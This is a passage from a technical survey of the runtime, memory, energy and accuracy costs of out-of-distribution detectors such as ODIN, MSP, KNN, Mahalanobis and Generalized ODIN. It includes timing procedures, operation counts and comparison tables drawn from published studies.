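Gu and colleagues measured ODIN on a newer GPU, the RTX 3090, with several batch sizes. They also split each batch across four such GPUs. Their times are relative to MSP on the same hardware:

| Images per batch | ODIN's time, one GPU | ODIN's time, four GPUs | Peak memory on one GPU, MSP | Peak memory on one GPU, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 2.26 | 2.3 GB | 3.8 GB |
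| 4 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 2.6 GB | 4.2 GB |
| 16 | 1.83 | 1.44 | 3.9 GB | 5.6 GB |

For a single image, the slowdown is about what we would expect from the 3F total. Gu and colleagues attribute the smaller slowdown at larger batches to the backward pass's time being spread over more images. This can't fully explain a ratio of 1.83, because ODIN runs two forward passes in sequence and should take at least twice as long as MSP even if the backward pass took no time. The ratio suggests that the timing also included work that both methods do once, such as moving images to the GPU, which lowers the ratio without making ODIN faster.

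Extra passes add much less time when they can run in parallel. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes a detector that makes 25 slightly altered copies of an image and runs them through the network as one batch. On an RTX 4060 Ti this took 11.43 ms per image, only 19% longer than the 9.6 ms for MSP. A single CIFAR-10 image leaves most of a modern GPU idle, so the copies can use the spare capacity.

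ODIN can't run its forward passes in parallel on a single image, because the second pass uses an altered image, and altering it requires a gradient that can only be computed after the first pass. ODIN's 3F therefore takes longer than the other detector's 25F when images arrive one by one on a fast GPU. On a GPU that is already fully loaded, ODIN would be faster, because the other detector's 25 passes would use 25 times the capacity of a single pass.

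### How to time a detector

Since results depend so much on the setup, a user who cares about delay should time ODIN and MSP on their own system. The following procedure avoids the problems above:

1. Use the hardware, software and number format that the finished system will use. Speed on one device is a poor guide to another. *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) ran detectors on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer, and found that most became slower on its GPU when converted from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, probably because the conversion itself took time.
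2. Fix the processor's clock speed if possible, so that it doesn't slow down as it warms up. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of energy use in small computers, locked all the clocks of its Jetson and kept it in a 15-watt mode.
3. Match the batch size to the way inputs arrive. A camera that needs an immediate answer calls for batches of one. A service that sorts stored photographs overnight can use the largest batch that fits in memory.
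4. Discard the first runs, which include one-off work such as allocating memory. Gu and colleagues did ten warm-up runs before 50 timed ones.
5. Make the program wait for the GPU before reading the clock. A program normally hands work to the GPU and carries on at once, so without this synchronisation it may record only the time taken to submit the work.
6. Start the clock when the raw image arrives and stop it when both the class and the accept-or-reject decision are ready. Timing the score calculation separately helps to locate a delay, but it can't replace the end-to-end time. The timings in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, for example, start only after the network's forward pass.
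7. Record every run and report the median and the slowest cases, such as the 99th percentile. Fifty runs are too few for this. A thousand runs leave ten above the 99th percentile.

Small details of the setup can also affect timings. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) timed its models on 1,000 images stored on a Jetson's memory card, and turned off automatic correction of the computer's clock so that an adjustment couldn't corrupt a measurement.

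Repeating the ODIN timing with weight gradients switched off can also show whether computing them adds to the slowdown. If the time doesn't change, either the program was already skipping them or something other than arithmetic limits the speed.

The slowest cases matter most when inputs arrive continuously. The 2022 study of real-time detectors raised the frame rate until each detector fell behind and a backlog formed. A camera that sends ten images a second leaves 100 ms to process each one. In Macêdo and colleagues' CPU measurements, plain inference with the DenseNet takes 18.1 ms, which would leave the processor idle most of the time. Preprocessing followed by another forward pass takes about 260 ms, so the processor would finish fewer than four images a second. The queue would then grow by about six images a second, or 22,000 an hour, and the delay would keep increasing instead of staying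 at a quarter of a second.

### Measuring energy

The energy figures for ODIN are estimates. Macêdo and colleagues list energy consumption as at least three times higher, but according to the note to their timings, they presumed that energy rises in proportion to delay. Macêdo and Ludermir repeat the claim as a fourfold increase in "power consumption", which confuses power with energy. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts, and ODIN may hardly change it, since the same chip works for longer. The energy for each image, measured in joules, is the average power multiplied by the time, so it rises in proportion to delay only if the average power stays the same.

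To measure it, a user runs the detector on N images while a sensor records the power P₁, P₂ and so on, at short intervals of Δt seconds:

energy per image = (P₁ + P₂ + …) · Δt / N

*Real-Time Sensing of Inaccessible Physical Fields* (2026) used this method for a network unrelated to OOD detection. It ran 310 inputs one at a time on a Jetson, added up the power readings for the whole board and averaged three complete runs.

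The power sensor should cover the whole board. In one stage of a test in *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026), the GPU's supply line drew 29.7 watts and the CPU's 8.1, so a reading from the GPU alone would have missed about a fifth of the two combined. The sensor should also sample quickly. *PolyThrottle* (2023) used the Jetson's built-in sensors, which can take readings every few milliseconds, instead of a multimeter that took one a second. With a slow meter, the only option is to repeat the inference for several minutes and divide the total energy by the number of runs.

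*Seeing at the Edge* (2026) records the device's idle power and marks a trial as invalid if the supply voltage leaves its normal range or the sensor takes too few samples. It also points out that many sensor errors cancel when comparing two methods measured with the same board and sensor, but remain in absolute energy figures. The ratio of ODIN's energy to MSP's is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone.

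Idle power needs a decision. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* includes it and treats it as a constant that cancels when comparing models. That works for power but not for energy if one method takes longer, because the device then idles for longer too. Here is an invented example for a board that draws 5 watts when idle:

| | Time per image | Average power | Energy, idle included | Energy above idle |
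|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 20 ms | 12 W | 0.24 J | 0.14 J |
| ODIN | 70 ms | 11 W | 0.77 J | 0.42 J |

ODIN takes 3.5 times as long as MSP but uses 3.2 times the energy when idle power is included, as it should be for a device that switches off between images. Excluding idle power lowers the ratio to 3.0, which suits a device that stays on anyway. With idle power included, a 50 watt-hour battery (180,000 joules) would last for 750,000 images with MSP and about 234,000 with ODIN.

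No one seems to have published measurements of ODIN's energy use in joules. The nearest work is on test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts itself to new conditions while in use. *FORGE* (2026) measured the energy used by one such method on microcontrollers, but the method was designed to need only forward passes. The energy a backward pass uses at test time on a small device must still be inferred from timings.

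### Devices that can't compute gradients

On some hardware ODIN isn't slow but impossible, at least without a good deal of extra engineering.

Preprocessing also increases memory use, though this is a milder problem than the slowdown. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* notes that the activations kept for the backward pass take up more memory as the network gets deeper and wider and the batch grows. In Gu and colleagues' test, ODIN's peak memory for one image was 1.5 GB higher than MSP's, which is negligible on a large GPU but too much for many small devices.

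Skipping the weight gradients can also save memory. Computing a convolutional layer's weight gradient requires the layer's stored input, but computing its input gradient requires only the filters and the gradient passed back from the next layer. Most of what must still be stored is for the non-linear steps. A ReLU, the common step that sets negative numbers to zero, needs only one bit per number to record whether it was set to zero. The actual saving depends on the library.

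The lack of software support for backpropagation is the harder problem. Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning they store and process numbers as small integers, often 8-bit, to save memory and time. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) states that accelerators' integer routines for such networks don't implement backpropagation. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (2024) makes a similar point about networks built into reconfigurable chips, whose weights can't be changed after deployment. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) goes further, saying that methods relying on backpropagation can't be applied to quantised models at all.

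According to *FORGE*, several systems can run backpropagation through a quantised network on a small device. But they add back features that inference software leaves out, including a record of every operation and a more precise copy of the weights.

All four papers are about adaptation methods, most of which change the network's weights. Some of their objections don't apply to ODIN, which never updates weights, so it needs no optimiser and can't cause the network to drift over time. But ODIN still needs a gradient with respect to the input pixels. Rounded numbers stay constant under small changes and then jump, so their true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and software has to substitute an approximate one.

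Quantisation can also erase the perturbation. With ε = 0.0014, each pixel value moves by about a third of one step on a 256-level scale. If the network accepts only whole steps, every pixel rounds back to its original value and the second forward pass repeats the first. The detector would then run all three passes but benefit only from the temperature. An ε of 0.002 is just over half a step and would round up to a full one, making the perturbation about twice as large as intended.

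There are two workarounds, but neither is attractive. A device could keep a second, unquantised copy of the network for ODIN, but this uses more memory and loses the speed that quantisation was meant to provide. It could also estimate the gradient without a backward pass, by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the score changes. That takes 3,072 extra forward passes for a CIFAR image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photograph.

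### A daily bill for a million images

Suppose a service classifies a million images a day and pays $0.50 an hour for any processor. The first two rows of the table use the operation count for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where F is about 8.2 billion, and assume a GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations a second on large batches. The last two rows use Macêdo and colleagues' times for the much smaller DenseNet on CIFAR-10, with images processed one at a time and a forward pass added after preprocessing.

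| Setting | Plain inference | With ODIN | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, large batches, 3F | 0.23 hours | 0.68 hours | $0.23 |
| ResNet-50, large batches, 4F | 0.23 hours | 0.91 hours | $0.34 |
| DenseNet, one at a time, GPU | 3.2 hours | 14.1 hours | $5.44 |
| DenseNet, one at a time, CPU | 5.0 hours | 72.4 hours | $33.67 |

For the service with large batches, the added cost is trivial, and 3F and 4F differ by only eleven cents a day. The CPU service pays about $12,300 more a year and has to buy or rent more machines. One processor handles the day's million images in five hours without ODIN, but ODIN raises that to 72.4 hours, so the service needs four processors running most of the time.

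## Measuring the cost of detectors that leave the input unchanged

Many post-hoc detectors score an input without altering it. Many also add almost no computation to a forward pass, although a few need more computation than the classifier itself. Macêdo and Ludermir claimed in 2021 that all known methods for already trained networks either make inference inefficient or need a lot of extra computation to detect OOD inputs, but their own summary table lists energy-based detection as having neither problem.

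### Scores from the logits

The energy score uses the same logits as MSP but doesn't turn them into probabilities:

score = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Papers usually define energy as the negative of this quantity, so low energy indicates an ID input. The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. In the earlier example, a dog photograph with logits of 10, 9 and 0 had a lower MSP than an OOD image with logits of 6, 4 and 4. Their energy scores are 10.3 and 6.2, so the dog photograph correctly scores higher.

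The maximum logit score is simpler still, because it is just the largest logit. The number of operations needed for both scores grows only with the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each score takes at most a few thousand operations, about the same as MSP.

These scores often detect better than MSP. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared them on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over six OOD datasets, FPR95 was 48.7% with MSP and 26.2% with energy. On ImageNet, the energy score reduced FPR95 from 43.5% to 27.6% on one transformer network (ViT) but increased it from 67.0% to 72.7% on another (DeiT). It therefore needs testing on the network where it will be used.

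Oddly, ODIN and the maximum logit had almost the same FPR95 in this comparison. ODIN scored 26.35% and the maximum logit 26.36% on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, and they scored 65.77% and 65.78% on ResNet-50. This suggests that Guo and colleagues ran ODIN with little or no perturbation. With those settings, a user could get the same detection from the maximum logit and skip the extra passes.

### Overheads on ResNet-50

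*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* gives the most useful side-by-side count, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The figures below are per image, converted from batches of 200, and leave out the forward pass that every classification needs:

| Detector | Extra operations | Share of one forward pass | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 3,000 | below 0.0001% | none |
| DART | 1.5 million | 0.02% | 0.04 MB |
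| ViM | 4.3 million | 0.06% | 8.6 MB |
| CoRP | 50 million | 0.62% | 49 MB |
| RTL | 295 million | 3.6% | 17 MB |
| OODD | 2.6 billion | 32% | 5.3 GB |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 5.2 billion | 64% | 10.5 GB |
| MDS++ | 9.2 billion | 113% | 25 MB |

ODIN adds 300% by the same count. Five of the eight detectors here add less than 4%, so Macêdo and Ludermir's claim is wrong as a general statement. The claim was easier to defend in 2021, before ViM and DART existed, but the energy score had already appeared in 2020.

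DART is the paper's own detector, so its authors had an interest in the table's results. But readers can check most of the figures by hand, and the checks show which costs come from a method itself and which come from a particular program that implements it.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, works on the features f from the network's last hidden layer. On ResNet-50 these are 2,048 numbers. Training images vary a lot along some directions in this 2,048-dimensional space and very little along the rest. ViM measures how far a test image strays along the directions with little variation, and treats that distance as the logit of an extra "none of these" class:

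z₀ = α · ‖R(f − μ)‖

Here μ is a reference point computed from the trained network or its training features, R picks out the low-variation directions, and α is a constant that brings z₀ to the scale of the ordinary logits. The more probability the softmax assigns to the extra class, the more likely the input is to be OOD.

The number of stored values implies that R has 1,048 rows of 2,048 numbers. Multiplying R by the feature vector takes 2 × 1,048 × 2,048 operations, or 4.3 million, which is closer to 0.05% of the forward pass than to the printed 0.06%. ViM's computation grows with the length of the feature vector times the number of directions in R.

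DART needs even less, because it keeps only two running averages for each of a few layers, one of features that look ID and one of features that look OOD. It scores an image by which average is closer. This requirement grows with the total length of those features. DART also needs a stream of test images containing enough of both kinds, which the table doesn't show. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, its AUROC was 96.5% when half of each batch was OOD but 70.3% when only a tenth was. Starting with five evenly mixed batches and updating the averages more slowly raised the second figure to 96.2%, but a user may not have such batches.

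RTL fits a regression from features to detection scores on each new batch. Much of that work happens once per batch, so RTL's 3.6% share would probably be higher with batches smaller than 200. CoRP transforms the features and measures how well a few stored directions can reconstruct them.

### Searching the training set

The nearest-neighbour detector, usually called KNN, stores a feature vector for every training image. It scores a test image by the distance from its feature vector to the k-th closest stored one, with k = 200 in the ImageNet tests above. An image far from everything in the training set is probably OOD.

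ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images. KNN scales all feature vectors to length one, so a single dot product is enough to find the distance between two of them. A dot product of 2,048 numbers takes 2,048 multiplications and about as many additions:

1,281,167 × 2,048 × 2 ≈ 5.2 billion operations

The forward pass takes about 8.2 billion operations, which gives the 64% in the table. At four bytes per number, the stored vectors occupy 10.5 GB, about a hundred times the size of ResNet-50's weights.

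KNN's computation grows with the number of stored images and the length of the features, but does not depend on the rest of the network. With a network that needs ten times the computation but produces features of the same length, KNN's share would fall to 6.4%. Storing fewer vectors also reduces the computation. OODD keeps half of the training features and a small, changing collection of features from test images, and it needs about half of KNN's computation and storage.

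When an exhaustive search processes one image at a time, reading the stored vectors may take longer than the arithmetic. A GPU that reads 1,000 GB a second would need at least 10.5 ms to read them all once. A batch of 200 images can share that read, which reduces the reading time to about 0.05 ms per image.

KNN, ViM and the Mahalanobis detector also require statistics from the training images before they can be used. One pass through ImageNet takes about 17 minutes on the GPU assumed in the earlier example, so the computation is rarely a problem, but access to the images may be a problem if the user downloaded a trained network without its training data.

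The stored statistics can also stop matching the incoming images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* tested this with RegNetY. When all the test images were corrupted, KNN's AUROC fell from 75.9% to 37.8% and ViM's from 87.6% to 30.3%, both worse than chance.

### Counterfactual distance

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) describes a search that takes more computation. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that the classifier would put in a different class. The detector finds a nearby counterfactual for every class except the predicted one, divides the distance to each by the input's distance from the training mean, and averages the results. A small average means the input lies close to the boundaries between classes, which is more typical of OOD inputs.

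In the version they timed, each counterfactual is simply the nearest training example that the classifier assigns to the required class. On a 28-core CPU, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the time grew almost in proportion to the number of classes searched:

| Classes searched | Time per image | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.24 ms | 14.9% |
| 50 | 4.53 ms | 14.1% |
| 75 | 6.65 ms | 14.1% |
| 100 | 8.74 ms | 13.8% |

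Searching only the 25 most probable classes saves about three quarters of the time but raises FPR95 by 1.1 percentage points. At the same rate per class, searching ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 87 ms, and its larger training set and longer features would increase that time.

Stoica and colleagues compare their 8.74 ms with 0.53 ms for fDBD, a detector that approximates the distances to the class boundaries with a formula. But the fDBD figure comes from a GPU and a ten-class problem, so the sixteenfold difference is weak evidence about which method is faster. They also don't report how long the forward pass takes on their CPU, so the slowdown can't be calculated.

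Much of the 8.74 ms may come from how the search is implemented. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, and Stoica and colleagues' ResNet-18 produces 512 features for each. Comparing one image with all of them takes about 77 million operations, which a 28-core CPU should finish in well under a millisecond. Stoica and colleagues suggest that a search designed for GPUs would be faster.

The detection results are too mixed to show whether the search is worthwhile. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 of 13.8% was far below the 50.5% of the best competing detector, ViM. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset, its FPR95 was 33.6%, only slightly below fDBD's 35.0%, and on CIFAR-10 fDBD did slightly better. The nearest training images found by the search can also help a person see why the detector rejected an input.

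### Mahalanobis distance and wasted computation

MDS++ is a version of the Mahalanobis detector that scales the features to length one and doesn't perturb the image. It stores only 25 MB but has the largest overhead in the table, at 113% of a forward pass, although nearly all of that computation is avoidable.

The detector stores 1,000 class means but only one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, because all the classes share a covariance matrix Σ. For each class, it calculates the squared distance D = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ). Multiplying f − μ by the matrix takes 8.4 million operations (2 × 2,048²). Repeating this for 1,000 classes takes 8.4 billion, slightly more than the forward pass.

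The published count is 9.2 billion. The extra 0.8 billion is exactly the amount that a programming shortcut would add. The shortcut multiplies each image's result by the difference vectors of all 200 images in the batch, then keeps only the product with that image's own vector. The other 199 products are wasted, and a larger batch would waste more.

Whitening removes most of the remaining work. Since Σ is the same for every class, a program can find a matrix W in advance such that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The distance then becomes

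D = ‖Wf − Wμ‖²

The program can also calculate Wμ for all 1,000 classes in advance. For each test image, it multiplies the features by W once, which takes 8.4 million operations. It then subtracts each stored Wμ, squares the differences and adds them up, which takes another 6.1 million operations for all the classes. The total is 14.5 million operations, or 0.18% of a forward pass. The published count is more than 600 times as large. Both methods give the same scores, apart from rounding.

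The trick works only if all classes share one covariance matrix. With a separate matrix for each class, the program would need a different W for each class, so it couldn't avoid the 8.4 billion operations, and the matrices would fill about 17 GB.

Timings by Guo and colleagues also suggest that a Mahalanobis score can be cheap. They processed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a DenseNet:

| Detector | Total time | Added to feature extraction |
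|---|---|---|
| None (feature extraction only) | 218.4 s | – |
| Mahalanobis | 221.5 s | 1.4% |
| Dynamic covariance (their own) | 235.6 s | 7.9% |
| GradNorm | 473.7 s | 117% |

However, these percentages depend on a slow baseline. Feature extraction took about 22 ms per tiny image, which suggests that they ran the images one at a time. The Mahalanobis score added 0.3 ms and their own score added 1.7 ms. If the network had needed only 2 ms per image, the two scores would have increased that time by about 16% and 86%.

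Their own detector adjusts the covariance matrix for each test image by subtracting a matrix vvᵀ built from part of that image's features. Their algorithm then inverts the whole matrix again, which takes roughly 2n³ operations for a feature length of n. For ResNet-50's 2,048 features, this would be 17 billion operations, about twice as many as the forward pass.

There is a shortcut here too, called the Sherman–Morrison formula:

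(Σ − vvᵀ)⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + Σ⁻¹vvᵀΣ⁻¹ / (1 − vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The formula computes the new inverse from the old one, so the work for each image grows with n² instead of n³. Guo and colleagues use it in a proof but not in their algorithm.

### Gradient scores and Gram matrices

GradNorm is the slowest detector in those timings. It measures how strongly a loss function responds to changes in the network's weights, and the usual implementation computes this with a backward pass. Because weight gradients are summed over a batch, a simple implementation also has to process images one at a time to score each one separately.

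In its standard form, though, GradNorm needs the gradient only for the last layer's weights, and that gradient has a simple formula. The score is

‖f‖₁ · (|p₁ − 1/N| + … + |p_N − 1/N|)

where p₁ to p_N are the softmax probabilities for the N classes. The forward pass has already produced the features and the logits, so the score takes about 10,000 extra operations on ResNet-50 and no backward pass. Scores that use gradients from earlier layers don't have this shortcut. Their cost grows with the depth the gradient has to reach, up to about 2F for the whole network.

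The Gram-matrix detector measures how strongly the channels of a layer respond together. For a layer with C channels and P positions in the image, it multiplies every pair of channels position by position and sums the products, which takes about 2C²P operations. It then checks whether these sums fall within the range seen in training images of the predicted class.

ResNet-50's four main stages end with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. The number of positions falls by a factor of four each time, from 3,136 to 49, so each stage needs about 411 million operations, and together they add 20% of a forward pass. The detector also repeats the calculation with the activations raised to different powers, and ten powers would add about 2F in total. Calculating each pair of channels only once can save nearly half of this. Macêdo and Ludermir are right that this detector leaves classification fast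 but adds a lot of computation to detection.

### Running several networks or passes

Some detectors measure disagreement between several predictions. A deep ensemble trains K networks of the same design from different random starting weights and runs all of them on each input. This takes KF per input, and K times the training and storage of a single network. An ensemble of five adds 400% to a single forward pass, more than ODIN does.

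Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, each time switching off a different random selection of its units. Thirty passes take 30F if the dropout starts near the input. If dropout affects only the last few layers, the earlier layers can run once and only those last layers need repeating. The method needs a network trained with dropout, which a standard ResNet-50 is not.

An underused GPU can run these passes in parallel, as with the 25 altered copies described earlier, but the total computation still grows in proportion to the number of passes. An ensemble usually also improves classification accuracy, so detection needn't be the only reason for the extra computation.

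### Text models

In a model that writes text, a detector can save time by rejecting an input before the writing starts. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested this on PEGASUS, a transformer that summarises news articles. Its encoder turns each token (a word or part of one) in the article into a vector, and its decoder then writes the summary one token at a time.

The Mahalanobis detector averages an article's token vectors and scores the result. Averaging can hide unusual text. If normal articles contain vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD article contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both average to zero. AP-OOD instead learns a set of directions and, for each one, takes a weighted average that favours the tokens pointing that way. Hofmann and colleagues report these times for 32 texts of 512 tokens on an A100 GPU:

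| Step | Time | Relative to the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | 0.52 ms | 1.8% |
| AP-OOD score | 6.58 ms | 23% |
| Encoder | 28.43 ms | 100% |
| Generating the summaries | 34,940 ms | about 1,230 times |

AP-OOD takes only 13 times as long as the Mahalanobis score, although it needs around 400 times as much arithmetic in this setting. Most of the Mahalanobis score's time is probably the fixed overhead of starting operations on the GPU. AP-OOD's running time grows in proportion to the number of tokens and, once the model is large enough, to the number of learned directions. The encoder's time grows faster than the text length, so AP-OOD takes a smaller share of the total time on longer texts.

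AP-OOD may save more time than it adds, because texts it flags as OOD need not be summarized. On four OOD datasets, it had an average FPR95 of 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis score, so it caught about 35 more of every 100 OOD texts. It takes about 0.19 ms more per text, while each summary takes about 1.1 seconds to generate. If skipping a summary saves all of that time, the time saved equals the time added when about one text in 2,000 is OOD.

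This result depends heavily on the generation time, and the paper isn't consistent about it. In the table the encoder takes less than 0.1% of the total, but Hofmann and colleagues write elsewhere that it takes about 10%. If 10% is right, a summary would take only about 8 ms, and AP-OOD would break even when one text in 15 is OOD. AP-OOD also doesn't always improve detection much. On English-to-French translation, it lowered the average FPR95 only from 80.5% to 75.3%.

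Detectors that examine the finished text can't save any generation time. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model, needs almost no extra computation, but it is available only after the model has written the summary. Its average FPR95 on the summarisation task was 63.2%, which was also worse than that of the Mahalanobis score from the encoder.

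## Checking whether training for detection lowers classification accuracy

A training-based detector changes the classifier's weights, so a user can't recover lost accuracy by switching the detector off. Published drops in accuracy range from zero to more than fifteen percentage points, and a few methods appear to raise accuracy. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between two training runs of the same network, and others come from unequal comparisons.

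### Why accuracy might fall

The most obvious cause is that the network has to learn two things at once. In outlier exposure, which trains on outlier images as well as ordinary ones, the loss is

L = L_class + λ · L_outlier

L_class is the usual classification loss. For an outlier image, L_outlier = −(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N, which is smallest when all N classes get the same probability. The constant λ sets the weight of L_outlier. If "dog" is a class and the outliers include wolves, lowering the network's confidence on wolves will probably also lower it on dogs that look like wolves. Accuracy falls only if another class then gets a higher probability than "dog", so a network can become much less confident without making many more mistakes.

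The two terms do conflict in practice. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained several detectors on photographs of apple leaves. With a large λ and a high learning rate, outlier exposure made the network give nearly uniform predictions on ordinary leaves. Another method, WOODS, learns from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. Its validation accuracy fell by 20%, which Shah fixed with several changes, including a cap on the weight of a detection term. Because better settings fixed both failures, these results show that the objectives can compete, but not how much accuracy a well-tuned detector loses.

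Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, is known to lower classification accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, and most of those with below-normal accuracy were adversarially trained. These networks were trained for robustness, not OOD detection. Macêdo and Ludermir list an accuracy drop for ACET, a detector that does use adversarial training, but give no figure.

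Strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training images too closely, seems to do little harm to accuracy by itself. Hsu and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with 70% dropout, which switches off a random 70% of the features feeding the output layer at each training step. Adding dropout lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 78.2%. Macêdo and colleagues tried label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than 100% probability for the correct class. On CIFAR-100 it lowered a DenseNet's accuracy by 0.5 points and raised a ResNet's by 0.4, both within the variation between runs.

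A detector may also need some ID images for tuning, which leaves fewer for training. Macêdo and colleagues raise this objection to Generalized ODIN, which used the same CIFAR images for choosing ε and for testing. They argue that holding out training images to choose ε would have made the accuracy drop larger than reported. This is still a conjecture, and the effect is probably small. Choosing ε needs no class labels, so unlabelled images from the deployed system would work. Even if a user took 1,000 images from CIFAR's training set, 98% of it would remain for training.

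The remaining possible cause of lower classification accuracy is the extra output layer that some detectors add. Macêdo and Ludermir think this layer makes a network more likely to overfit, and Generalized ODIN is their main example.

### Generalized ODIN's accuracy drop

Generalized ODIN gets each logit by dividing a match score hᵢ by a learned number g. The recommended version uses cosine similarity for hᵢ, while other versions use Euclidean distance or the inner product found in an ordinary output layer. According to Macêdo and Ludermir, a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 loses nearly 3% accuracy with this method. With heavy dropout, they say, accuracy falls by about 1%, but detection "plunges approximately 10%".

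Hsu and colleagues give the original figures. The AUROC values below are averages over their eight OOD datasets, without pixel perturbation:

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with dropout | AUROC | AUROC with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-34 | 78.5% | 78.2% | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| Cosine version | 75.8% | 77.2% | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| Euclidean version | 76.2% | 77.2% | 95.1% | 88.3% |
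| Inner-product version | 76.0% | 77.4% | 72.3% | 85.1% |

"Nearly 3%" fairly describes the cosine version's loss of 2.7 points, and the other two versions lose 2.3 and 2.5. With dropout, the loss is about 1 point if the ordinary network also has dropout. For someone who would otherwise train without dropout, the relevant baseline is 78.5%, and the loss is 1.1 to 1.3 points.

The claim about detection is right only for the cosine version, whose AUROC falls by 9 points with dropout. The Euclidean version's AUROC falls by 7 points, and the inner-product version's rises by 13. Two of the eight OOD datasets are random noise, which few users need to detect. On the other six, dropout lowers the cosine version's AUROC from 92.5% to 86.7%, which is still above the 76.6% of the ordinary network without dropout. The cosine version therefore keeps about two thirds of its improvement over the ordinary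 network on real images.

The accuracy loss occurs mostly on CIFAR-100 and is at most 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has only 500 images. Larger networks also tend to lose more accuracy. The three versions lose 0.8 to 1.6 points on a ResNet-10 and 2.3 to 2.6 on a ResNet-50.

All of this is consistent with overfitting, but the number of added weights can't be the reason, because the divisor g adds only about 500 to a network that has 21 million. Hsu and colleagues suggest instead that g gives the network another way to reduce its loss. Suppose there are only two classes, and a dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "dog" and 0.5 with "cat". With g = 0.1, the logits are 6 and 5, and "dog" gets 73% of the probability. If g shrinks to 0.02, the logits become 30 and 25, and "dog" gets 99.3%.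 The loss is then close to zero, although the network hasn't learned to tell dogs from cats any better. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an ordinary network can do something similar by making an image's feature vector longer.

The inner-product version uses the same kind of calculation as an ordinary output layer and still loses 2.5 points, so cosine similarity can't be the main cause. Its main differences from the ordinary network are the divisor and the lack of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which Hsu and colleagues switched off for the part that computes hᵢ. Either change could be responsible for the loss.

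The same uncertainty applies to Scaled Cosine, a detector that multiplies cosine similarities by a learned scale. Macêdo and Ludermir report that it lowers accuracy by more than two percent in some cases, but don't specify which cases. Like Generalized ODIN, it adds a layer and removes weight decay from the last layer. Retraining each network with weight decay restored would show which change lowers accuracy.

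### Twelve methods under common rules

Zhang and colleagues provide an independent check on Generalized ODIN and eleven other training-based detectors. They trained a ResNet-18 three times with each method. This table gives the mean accuracy, the standard deviation between runs and the difference from ordinary training:

| Method | Outlier images | CIFAR-100 | Change | ImageNet-200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
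| Ordinary training | no | 77.25 ± 0.10 | – | 86.37 ± 0.08 | – |
| VOS | no | 77.20 ± 0.10 | −0.05 | 86.23 ± 0.19 | −0.14 |
| MOS | no | 76.98 ± 0.20 | −0.27 | 85.60 ± 0.20 | −0.77 |
| ConfBranch | no | 76.59 ± 0.27 | −0.66 | 85.92 ± 0.07 | −0.45 |
| LogitNorm | no | 76.34 ± 0.17 | −0.91 | 86.04 ± 0.15 | −0.33 |
| RotPred | no | 76.03 ± 0.38 | −1.22 | 86.37 ± 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Generalized ODIN | no | 74.46 ± 0.04 | −2.79 | 84.56 ± 0.28 | −1.81 |
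| ARPL | no | 70.70 ± 1.08 | −6.55 | 83.95 ± 0.32 | −2.42 |
| CSI | no | 61.60 ± 0.46 | −15.65 | not run | – |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 76.84 ± 0.42 | −0.41 | 85.82 ± 0.21 | −0.55 |
| MCD | yes | 75.83 ± 0.04 | −1.42 | 86.12 ± 0.17 | −0.25 |
| MixOE | yes | 75.13 ± 0.06 | −2.12 | 85.71 ± 0.07 | −0.66 |
| UDG | yes | 71.54 ± 0.64 | −5.71 | 68.11 ± 1.24 | −18.26 |

Zhang and colleagues describe most of the drops in accuracy as "within 1%". This is true on ImageNet-200, where three of the eleven methods lose more than one percentage point, but not on CIFAR-100, where seven of the twelve do. Losses on CIFAR-10 are generally smaller. From a baseline of 95.06%, Generalized ODIN loses 0.36 points, outlier exposure 0.43, ARPL 1.40 and CSI 3.90.

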